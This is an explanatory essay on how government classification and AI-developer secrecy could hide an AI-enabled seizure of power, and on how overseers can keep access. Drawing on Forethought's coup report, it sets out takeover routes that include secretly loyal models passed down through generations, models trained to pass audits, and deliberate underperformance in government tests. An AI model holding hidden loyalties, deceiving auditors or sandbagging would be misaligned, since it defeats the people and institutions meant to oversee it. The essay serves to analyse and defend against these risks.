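# Government classification and developer secrecy as cover for seizing power with AI, and how overseers can keep access

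## What government classification and developer secrecy are

Governments and the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) both keep secrets about it. Governments do this mainly through classification, the formal marking of information as secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. Developers rely on trade-secret law, contracts with their staff and their freedom not to publish. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect stolen the model, and a public list of unpatched software flaws would help attackers first. But the same secrecy could hide an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a small group tries to use advanced AI to gain or keep political control by illegitimate means. How easily it could do so depends on the rules about who may declare information secret, who may then see it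 and who can object.

### Classification in the United States

American classification rests mostly on a presidential order, Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which a president can replace at any time by signing another. The order is still in force. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system, described it as the source of the current rules. White House staff began reviewing the rules in June 2022, but their work through 2024 produced no new policy, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

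The order sets three levels of classification, based on the harm that a leak "reasonably could be expected" to do to national defense or foreign relations: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage, but does not have to actually do so, as Goitein (2023) pointed out in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, her testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. Ordinarily, no one reviews officials' classification decisions.

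Information must also fall into one of eight categories. These include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, so a test of how well a model breaks into computer networks would easily qualify. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The order therefore doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself and never hands over, however dangerous it may be. The order bars officials from classifying anything to conceal violations of law, but this ban works only if someone enforces it.

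The president and vice president can classify information, as can agency heads and other designated officials, who may delegate the power further in writing. In the 2024 fiscal year, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this power, 694 of them at the Top Secret level. These officials make the original decisions about what is secret. Other people who write documents using classified material lack that authority and carry the existing markings forward, usually with the help of an agency guide. This is called "derivative classification", and it accounts for most secret documents. According to Goitein, there were about 50,000 original decisions in 2017 and nearly 50 million derivative ones.

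### Clearances, need to know and special access programs

A security clearance is official permission to receive classified information up to a given level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), only a federal agency can grant one. The agency must sponsor the applicant, and it decides after investigators examine the applicant's background. The same procedure covers employees of private contractors. An AI company that takes on classified work must therefore get government approval for each engineer who needs to see the secret material, and a manager or board member without a clearance may be unable to learn what those engineers are doing.

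To read a classified file, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that their task requires that particular secret. Under Executive Order 13526, the executive branch determines who has a need to know, and the task must be a lawful and authorized function of government. Some intelligence about sources and methods is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which has higher eligibility standards.

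A special access program is a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level requires, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about it. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create one: the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State departments. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small", and the agency head must review the program every year. The agency head may limit even the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

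Goitein reported that the Pentagon's list of code names for these programs once ran to 300 pages. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, joked that only God could see all the programs. Their number does make oversight difficult, although Congress has its own reporting rules for them.

### Who controls the clearances

The executive branch decides which congressional aides may read its secrets, even though those aides work for the people who oversee it. According to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023), a trade-press article, the House and the Senate each have a security office that handles applications, but neither office conducts investigations or grants clearances. The executive branch can also revoke clearances. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Himes (2025), a Democratic congressman, objected that at least two people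 on a list of revocations were working for Congress at the time.

Members of Congress need no security clearance because the Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office, and neither the president nor an agency can add to them. This limits executive power, but perhaps less than it seems to, because legislators briefed on a secret AI system have little means of checking what they are told if they cannot bring anyone able to question the engineers.

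Some of the limits on Congress's access to classified information come from its own rules. Each House member may have at most two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, and may ask their party leader for a waiver. Committee staff do not count toward these limits, so most of the expertise is concentrated in the committees.

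Need to know is more contentious. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that under congressional rules the relevant congressional office decides whether an aide needs a given secret, while the executive maintains that the originating agency decides. In practice the agency has the documents, and Congress has to ask for them. Congress could settle much of this by statute, because it shares authority over national security with the president. At the hearing where Goitein testified, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023), Senator Rand Paul argued that Congress had let that power slip and would not recover it by politely requesting information.

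### "Born secret" information and its possible extension to AI

Executive Order 13526 does not cover a large body of nuclear secrets, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects separately as "Restricted Data". This category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. Such information is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone works it out, without an official having to classify it, and stays secret until the government releases it. Even a physicist with no government job, contract or clearance can in principle create Restricted Data.

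Courts have not settled whether the Constitution lets the Act reach this far. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

Some people who fear advanced AI would like to treat AI research in a similar way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a scheme would fare in American courts, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. Agencies could classify forms of AI research, including work done outside government, even if the government did not own or control it. Researchers who published classified work would face consequences like those for disclosing other classified information.

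Mark and Scher think the idea is sound policy but faces large obstacles. Congress would have to pass a new law. Even then, a ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume these unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could restrict a finished model's weights more easily than the algorithms behind it.

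The nuclear comparison is weaker support than it first appears. As Mark and Scher acknowledge, the basic science of the atomic bomb was already public before the war, and bomb-makers lacked only the industrial plant. They answer that computer chips might be AI's equivalent of fissile material, and advances in algorithms its equivalent of nuclear science. That may be right, but then controlling chips is at least as important as controlling papers. Classification also makes oversight harder, which the nuclear precedent tends to obscure. A company researcher who describes an alarming result to a journalist today risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Under a classification scheme, the same researcher could face prosecution, and the officials who decided what was secret might be the people the warning concerned.

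### Secrecy inside AI companies

Scientists kept dangerous findings to themselves before any government required it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who feared a German atomic bomb, reportedly led colleagues in withholding papers from publication, beginning with one of his own in February 1940. Mark and Scher describe probably the most important case, a withheld measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

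AI developers have adopted the same practice. In what is called safety secrecy, a developer withholds models, methods or findings because publishing them could help someone do harm. In an early example, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. A developer can keep using a withheld model inside the company, which is known as internal deployment, and can give a few chosen outsiders access as trusted partners.

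Commercial secrecy protects much of the same information. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods fit this definition well. Employees, contractors and outside testers who sign nondisclosure agreements also promise not to reveal what they learn. A developer may have both safety and commercial reasons for withholding the same information, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which reason led to it.

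State and company secrecy increasingly apply to the same AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the government produces its own test results, officials can classify them if they meet the other conditions for classification, even though the model still belongs to the company.

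### How state and company secrecy differ

Classification and developer secrecy differ most plainly in their legal penalties. A person who leaks classified information can go to prison and will usually lose their clearance and career, while someone who breaks a nondisclosure agreement can expect to be fired or sued. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, but federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

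Officials who classify work must apply a written test and set a date or event for declassification, by default ten years away and normally no more than 25. Company executives can keep a finding secret indefinitely or publish it at any time without applying any such test, and a new chief executive may be enough to change the policy.

On paper, the government offers better ways to appeal secrecy than developers do. Anyone with authorized access to a secret may challenge its classification, first within the agency and then before the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel. The panel's decisions bind the whole government unless the president overturns them, so the last stage of the internal appeal is worthless if the president is party to the wrongdoing. The panel's members also come from the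 executive branch. The Information Security Oversight Office counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline. The executive order on classification creates no right that a person can enforce in court, although a judge may review a classification when someone sues under the Freedom of Information Act.

Outsiders have no formal process for appealing a company's refusal to publish. To get the information, they need a subpoena, a court order or a law that requires disclosure. But a company cannot itself classify information, and it cannot tell a congressional committee that the committee lacks a need to know. An overseer with the legal power to compel disclosure will often get more information from a developer than from an intelligence agency.

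### The main oversight bodies

An oversight body is an institution that checks people in power and does not answer to them. In the United States, the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress examine secret programs and help decide whether to fund them. On the most sensitive matters, the executive may brief only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the top member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress. An inspector general investigates an agency from within and reports to its head and to Congress. Federal courts hear prosecutions and lawsuits seeking disclosure, and a special court rules in secret on foreign intelligence surveillance.

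Two other American bodies specialize in overseeing government secrecy, though neither is fully independent. The Information Security Oversight Office inspects how agencies classify information, but its director's appointment needs the president's approval, and it carried out only five on-site inspections in the 2024 fiscal year. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the president chooses five of the board's nine members, congressional leaders choose the other four, and the board can only recommend that the president release records.

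In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises their use of surveillance powers. In the Netherlands, one board (the TIB) must approve the most intrusive operations before they start, and a separate committee (the CTIVD) investigates the intelligence services' conduct. The European Union's AI Office supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but the EU's AI law exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

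## How secrecy could hide a seizure of power with AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Leaders could staff an institution with AI that obeys only them. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties to a particular person or group. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it against everyone else. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and executives of leading AI developers, who also have the most say over what information others can have.

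The report uses "coup" to cover both soldiers seizing a capital and an elected leader removing one check after another until none is left. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave Venezuela as the best example of the second kind. All three routes assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which was well beyond the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. The first two routes also assume that governments and armed forces have come to rely on such AI.

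The report discusses AI more than secrecy law. But comparing its three routes with the rules on classification and trade secrets gives a fairly clear idea of what plotters would need to hide, and from whom.

### AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders

A government could openly replace civil servants or soldiers with AI, citing efficiency or a foreign rival's progress. But the public may not see the instructions that determine whom the AI obeys when orders conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots would then obey illegal orders from the head of state.

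An outsider could discover this only by reading the instructions or testing the robots, but officials could classify the instructions and the test results as military capabilities. If they also put the work in a special access program, most members of Congress, the courts and many officers serving alongside the robots would know that the system existed but not whose orders it would follow in a constitutional crisis.

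The leader could then use the AI against opponents, for example by monitoring them or by enforcing rarely enforced laws only against them. A human tax inspector might notice that everyone selected for investigation belonged to the same party. When AI replaces the inspector, the evidence is in the orders and the usage logs, which secrecy keeps from judges, inspectors general and the people being investigated.

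Concealment matters less here than on the other two routes. Davidson told AXRP that a president could do most of this openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step. He thought it might even be legal under current law to program military robots to follow the commander in chief. So an overseer who looks only for hidden projects could miss the danger, because the secret may be a few lines of instructions inside a publicly known program.

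### Secret loyalties

Here the plotter also deceives the institution that uses the AI. In Forethought's main example, the chief executive of a leading developer first replaces the company's engineers with AI that follows orders, then tells that AI to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation of models passes the loyalty to the next. Eventually the company's AI designs or runs military systems, which behave normally until the executive orders otherwise.

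The executive would first have to deceive the company's own staff, who might notice an unexplained training run or strange training data. Companies have sound reasons to keep teams from seeing each other's work, and the same barriers would help the executive hide these signs. The executive would then have to deceive outside auditors, who, according to Forethought, need the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. A company can withhold all of this as commercially sensitive or dangerous to share. The auditors could then only question the model from outside, and its makers may have trained it to pass such questioning.

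Secrecy could also help a supplier deceive its military buyer. Once a system is classified, independent researchers can no longer examine it, so the buyer has to rely on its own experts. If the supplier is far ahead of everyone else, it may be the only organization able to check its own product.

The plotter could also work for the government. In another of the report's scenarios, the director of a centralized US project gradually replaces its researchers with AI, builds loyalty to himself into everything the project makes, and sends combat robots to surround the White House. Classifying such a project would keep most outside testers away without protecting the president from the director.

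Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But a 2025 paper argued that it would still be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because of the technical work required. The paper predicts that automated AI research will make this much easier. Detection methods will improve too, and the paper doesn't predict whether they will improve faster than methods of hiding loyalties.

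### Exclusive access

A developer that pulls ahead of its rivals may decide not to release its best model because it is too good at hacking or designing weapons. The public and other companies can then only guess at the model's abilities. Managers may restrict their own staff's access for the same reason, while executives exempt themselves, citing productivity, or senior officials demand access, citing national security. Once AI does the research, few employees need the best models.

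The few people left could understate their AI's capabilities. When Forethought published its report, nothing required developers to disclose publicly what their internally deployed models could do. A secretly loyal model could also do badly on purpose in government tests. The group could then use its advantage to plan election campaigns, look for loopholes in constitutional safeguards or break into the military's AI systems, and its opponents would not know how capable its AI was.

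The authors also describe a secret military build-up. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, which makes it almost impossible to hide. They argue that AI could design and manufacture weapons quickly and without human workers. This is probably the hardest part to conceal, since factories need land, electricity and machinery that outsiders can see, but outsiders may misunderstand what they are seeing. In one scenario, a company openly builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots, and uses them to make armed drones only when the government tries to break the company up.

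Secrecy as a route to seizing power is hard to police because every restriction it involves can be justified. A careful developer would keep a dangerous hacking model from the public, just as a developer plotting to seize power would. To tell the two apart, an overseer has to find out who still has access to the model and whether anyone independent can see what they do with it.

The routes can also reinforce one another. Exclusive access to AI that does AI research makes it easier to create secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A secretly loyal model can give the person it serves exclusive access in practice by working properly for them and underperforming for everyone else.

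### Why automation removes witnesses

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to the data Forethought cites, but very few in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson discussed this on AXRP, drawing on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing it. A small force can succeed this way even if most of the army dislikes the coup, because the soldiers who dislike it don't know how many others agree with them.

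Holding on to power takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. He said a regime with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace the people who will not cooperate.

Anyone a plot depends on can damage it by refusing to take part or by telling someone. Refusal works even when the plot is public, but telling someone matters only while it is secret. A clerk or technician who isn't taking part can also report something odd. An AI workforce trained simply to obey would neither refuse nor report, and it would leave fewer clerks and technicians to notice anything.

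Developers could instead build AI that reports a coup plot, as a human witness might. Forethought recommends that they train their models to refuse to help with coups, and configure them to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. But the people who decide how to train a model may be the ones asking for that help.

### The arithmetic of exposure

A plot may be more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

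Suppose each person who knows about a plot independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in any given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. A plot known to 1,000 people then has a 99.3% chance of being exposed within a year. The chance is 14% with 30 people and 4.9% with 10. Over five years, it rises to 53% for 30 people and 22% for 10. But if the plot needed only a year, a group of either size would probably keep it secret for long enough.

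Nobody has measured the true rate. The best-known attempt to estimate something like it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, *PLOS ONE*, 2016). Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could hide a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. He used three real scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each, he estimated how many people were involved and how long the secret lasted, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then. The resulting yearly rates per person ranged from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000, roughly 1,200 and 20 times lower than the illustrative 0.5%.

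| Yearly chance per person | 1,000 people | 30 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (illustrative) | 99.3% | 14% | 4.9% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 22% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.000409% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.004% |

The table applies the simple formula to all three rates. Grimes's own formula treats the result as a yearly rate rather than a probability. That makes little difference at his low rates but would cut the 99.3% to 63%. Using his lowest rate, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or about 1,250 for ten, with no more than a 5% chance of exposure.

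If Grimes's lowest rate were right, even 1,000 people would almost certainly keep a secret for a year, so automation would hardly matter for secrecy. The case for worrying about AI would then rest mainly on the loss of people who might refuse. But there are good reasons to doubt his rates, some suggesting that they are too high and others that they are too low.

Grimes's headcounts are much too high. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, to be generous to the conspirators. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 30 people had known about PRISM, Grimes's method would give a leak rate of about 0.4% per person per year, close to the illustrative figure.

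The choice of cases biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) pointed out that Grimes studied only plots that came to light, and no one can count the ones that didn't. If many plots stay hidden, the true leak rate is lower than the exposed cases suggest. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. With three cases, all American, it is hard to be sure that they did.

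Hagen also considered the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three scandals came out because a conspirator confessed. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst worked for the institutions involved, found out what was happening and objected. So *N* should probably count everyone in a position to notice a plot, not just those taking part. That makes automation more worrying, because it removes bystanders as well as accomplices.

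The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators fell over time, the formula made the total chance of exposure fall too, even though a secret that has come out stays out. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The main conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula but keeps the lowest leak rate from 2016, so it doesn't settle what the rate should be.

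### When people do not act independently

The assumption that people act independently may be a bigger problem than the rate. Leaders choose their staff, and a leader with something to hide will choose people who keep quiet. If there is a one-in-five chance that everyone in the group is completely loyal, the chance of exposure can't exceed 80%, however large the group is. People also watch what happens to colleagues who complain. They may be encouraged to speak up if a colleague gets a hearing, but the whole office may stay silent if the complaint ends that colleague's career.

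Need-to-know rules also make detecting a plot depend on very few people. A thousand people might each work on a piece of a project that looks lawful, with only five of them able to see what the pieces are for. The others could recognize the plot only if they managed to compare notes.

Officials are least independent of one another when they are copies of the same AI model. The copies have all had the same training, so if one would go along with an illegal order, the others probably would too. A government that replaces a thousand officials with a thousand copies has something closer to one official, so the model's behavior matters a great deal.

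Exposure does not always stop a plot, either. Hagen noted that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and that leaks and even confessions often fail to convince anyone. A seizure of power needs to stay hidden only until it is too late to reverse. The arithmetic therefore gives only the chance that someone speaks, which is higher than the chance that someone speaks in time and is believed.

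### Objections to the threat model

Many people doubt that anyone could keep a large AI project secret. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would probably be too big to hide from rival countries. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that so few researchers can advance frontier AI that outsiders might notice a government recruiting them for a secret program. Davidson agreed on the AXRP podcast that if a company told all its employees about a planned coup, the news would get out.

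This is a good argument against a secret project of that size, but a plot can hide inside a project that everyone knows about. Foreign spies may count the data centers correctly without knowing whom the AI obeys. Barnett also warns that controls based on tracking researchers would become far less effective if AI could do the research itself. Katzke and Futerman expect a race for superintelligence to concentrate power at home, and they expect its speed, secrecy and lack of public input to increase that concentration.

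Rival institutions offer better protection. Political scientists use the term "counterbalancing" for dividing armed force among several bodies so that none can easily seize power alone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control, accepts the comparison with computing but adds the condition that no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Davidson suggested a practical version to AXRP, in which two companies check each other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's AI controls a military robot while the other's can shut it down.

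Rival agencies and companies can check one another only if they can see enough to intervene. An agency head who controls a special access program can keep other agencies out of it. A single national AI project would leave no rival company to check it, which is one reason Forethought advises against centralizing development unless other risks make it necessary. If such a project goes ahead, Forethought wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

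Plotters would also find it difficult to keep a model's loyalty to them secret, especially in companies. Davidson gave several reasons on AXRP. Employees might test the model in ways the plotters had not foreseen. Records of the training data might survive, and someone with a better test might examine a stored copy of the model five years later. The loyalty would also have to carry over into hundreds of specialized military systems and get past contractors who review the designs and a military already on guard against foreign sabotage. Barriers between teams can hurt plotters too, because the people training a model cannot teach it to pass tests for hidden loyalties if they cannot see those tests.

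Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also argued that a company able to build an AI with hidden loyalties should worry that the AI has hidden goals of its own and is only pretending to serve the company. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep its most sophisticated tests to itself and never train the model to beat them. But he accepted that a company with this worry might hesitate to push its AI into the armed forces. These difficulties make the company route look considerably harder than the presidential one, since a president who claims legal authority for each step has much less to hide.

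The last objection is that openness has its own dangers. If a developer publishes a powerful model, or gives so many people access that someone steals it, a criminal group or foreign government could use it to seize power. Some AI secrets do need protection, and Forethought does not dispute this. It thinks that leaving a dangerous capability with a single actor creates a very high risk of a coup, while giving it to everyone invites misuse by terrorists and hostile states. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends giving access to several trusted bodies, such as auditors, government AI institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and having more than one of them monitor use.

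*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether powerful people are accountable and others can contest their decisions. The danger of theft is therefore a strong reason not to publish a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to stop an inspector from reading the logs of who used the model and for what.

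### How likely is it?

The report calls the risk "alarmingly high". Asked on AXRP for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He thought some conditions fairly likely, such as a handful of companies developing superintelligent AI, and others doubtful, such as an executive being willing to do something so extreme and the technical plan working. He suggested two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president are separate routes to a coup. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* (2025) also gives 10%, over the next 30 years.

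These figures reflect how worried Davidson is and are not based on data. Other writers have challenged the reasoning without offering a rival percentage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain why the available remedies would fail. Forethought offers explanations, including automated armies and undetectable loyalties, but they depend on technology whose limits nobody yet knows.

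*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* separates a coup from the gradual consolidation of power and considers consolidation probably more plausible. Forethought defines a coup broadly enough to include much of this consolidation, so the disagreement is partly about words, but it still affects where overseers should look first. If consolidation is more likely, overseers should watch current officeholders most closely, and much of the evidence will be in programs that those officeholders can legally run.

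## Deciding what has to stay secret

An overseer who asks about a secret AI program will usually be told that the details are too dangerous to share, and some of them will be. But as Goitein told senators in 2023, officials find it easier and faster to classify by rote than to think about each decision, and someone plotting to seize power would gladly leave the dangerous details mixed with the merely incriminating ones. The overseer has to separate the two, or make the owner of the secret do it.

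### Four questions for each item

1. What harm would disclosure do, and who would do it?
2. Would it be dangerous for anyone to have the information, or only for people without a clearance?
3. How long would the danger last?
4. Would a summary do instead?

A claim of harm should say who would use the information and what they would do with it, for example that criminals would use a flaw to break into hospitals. "It would damage national security" is too vague to check. In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Solicitor General Erwin Griswold had to argue the government's case. Goitein recounts that Griswold went through the items the agencies wanted to protect, quickly decided that most posed no serious threat, and defended the secrecy of only a fraction of them.

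The question about clearances matters most to an overseer. Most of the harms that officials cite would come from foreign spies or criminals, not cleared investigators, so a good reason to keep something from the public seldom justifies keeping it from a congressional committee. Some secrets are risky to share even with cleared people. Each extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and sharing the name of an informant abroad with almost anyone puts the informant at risk. Even then, an overseer can often test the model without having a copy of the weights, or question the informant's handler without learning the name.

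Some information stays secret for decades after the reason for secrecy has gone. Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, testified at the same hearing as Goitein. He had asked for records of a meeting at which outside experts, none of them cleared, prepared President George W. Bush to meet Vladimir Putin. The Bush library found 1,600 classified pages and told him it would take 12 years for them to enter the queue for declassification. Blanton wants every secret to have an expiry date from the start, partly to make officials think harder when they create it. An event can work better than a date, because secrecy set to expire "when the manufacturer has shipped the fix", for example, lasts only as long as the danger.

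Summaries are useful because the dangerous part of a document is often small enough to leave out. Senator Rand Paul complained at the hearing that agencies had classified even their conclusions about the origin of COVID-19, when they could have protected only the underlying sources and data. A summary can still reveal more than its author intended, since readers will combine it with what they already know.

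The table applies the four questions to nine kinds of information. An overseer should treat the answers as defaults and expect exceptions.

| Information | Harm from disclosure | Who should not have it | How long the danger lasts | What a summary could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves could run the model and remove its safeguards | Anyone not running it; overseers can test it without a copy | Until equally capable models are freely available | The model's existence and general abilities |
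| Hacking benchmarks | Developers could train for the test; attackers could learn techniques | Uncleared people, and developers whose models face the test | Until testers replace the questions | Skills tested, pass mark and result |
| Unpatched flaws | Attackers could strike before the repair | Anyone not repairing or checking them | Until most users install the fix | Number, severity and age of the flaws |
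| Biological protocols | Someone could make a dangerous pathogen | Anyone without a direct task | Possibly decades, as there may be no fix | That the model can help with such work, and how testers know |
| Intelligence sources | A government could arrest an informant or block a wiretap | Nearly everyone | An informant's lifetime, or until a wiretap ends | The conclusion and how confident analysts are |
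| A project's existence and budget | Rivals could speed up their own work | Uncleared people, at most | Usually short, as hiring and construction leave traces | Purpose, responsible agency and total cost |
| Who can use the model | Spies could target those people | Uncleared people, for names only | While each person has access | Offices, numbers and rules for approval |
| The instructions it follows | Users could learn to evade its safeguards | Uncleared people, for the safeguards only | Until developers change the safeguards | Whom it obeys, what it must refuse, and which orders prevail |
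| Legal opinions on its use | The facts could expose an operation | Uncleared people, for those facts only | Until the operation ends | The legal reasoning in full |

The last four rows hold most of the evidence of a seizure of power, and the case for keeping them secret is the weakest. A foreign laboratory cannot build a weapon by learning that a model obeys the president over the courts. A total budget usually doesn't reveal much either. The CIA released the government's intelligence budgets for 1997 and 1998, then insisted that figures from as far back as 1947 had to stay secret. It is hard to see how releasing the older figures would have endangered the country.

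### The security case for secrecy

The top rows of the table are different. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and researchers at leading AI companies. It concludes that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of top models and that some executives had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

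Harris and Harris interviewed national security professionals who thought it quite possible that China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, sabotage the company's remaining work and finish the job at home. If so, an American lead would be worth little without secrecy. Harris and Harris also worry about Chinese components in data centers and about employees whom a foreign government could pressure through relatives. A developer that tells the public exactly how it guards its weights makes all these attacks easier.

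Much of this is based on anonymous interviews. Harris and Harris also blacked out passages of the published version and randomized the length of the gaps, so outsiders cannot check some of the most serious claims. But they also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. It would be reckless to plan as if nobody were trying to steal the weights.

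A more general argument for caution is that officials can publish a secret later, but they can't take it back once it is published. When nobody knows how dangerous a finding is, waiting keeps both choices open. This argument is strong for a short delay with an end date, but weaker for long or open-ended secrecy, because a successful seizure of power may be just as hard to reverse as a leak. It also conflicts with the American rule against classifying in cases of significant doubt.

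Harris and Harris want oversight even when security is at stake, with safeguards modeled on the nuclear chain of command so that "no single person or group can wield this technology unchecked".

Their interviews also show how company secrecy can fail to keep out spies. A former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the US government. Because China can spy on American companies and American agencies generally may not, Harris and Harris thought the Chinese government might at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government did. That was in April 2025, before the US government began its pre-release reviews, but a developer can still withhold information from its overseers while failing to protect it from theft.

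### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

At the 2023 Senate hearing, committee chairman Gary Peters said experts estimated that between 50 and 90 percent of classified material could safely be made public. People who argue for more openness often repeat this range. In written testimony, Goitein traced it to a few people's judgments rather than a survey.

The lower figure comes from Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official for counterintelligence and security, who told a House subcommittee in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. The upper figure has two sources. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets. A 1970 Pentagon science task force wrote that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by "perhaps as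 much as 90 percent".

Goitein cites no count of documents behind any of these figures, and they don't measure the same thing. The 1970 task force considered only science and technology, while McDaniel described officials' reasons for classifying. Goitein defines overclassification to include marking a document Top Secret when Confidential would do. If Haave meant the same, some of the documents in her half would still need protection. All three estimates are older than modern AI.

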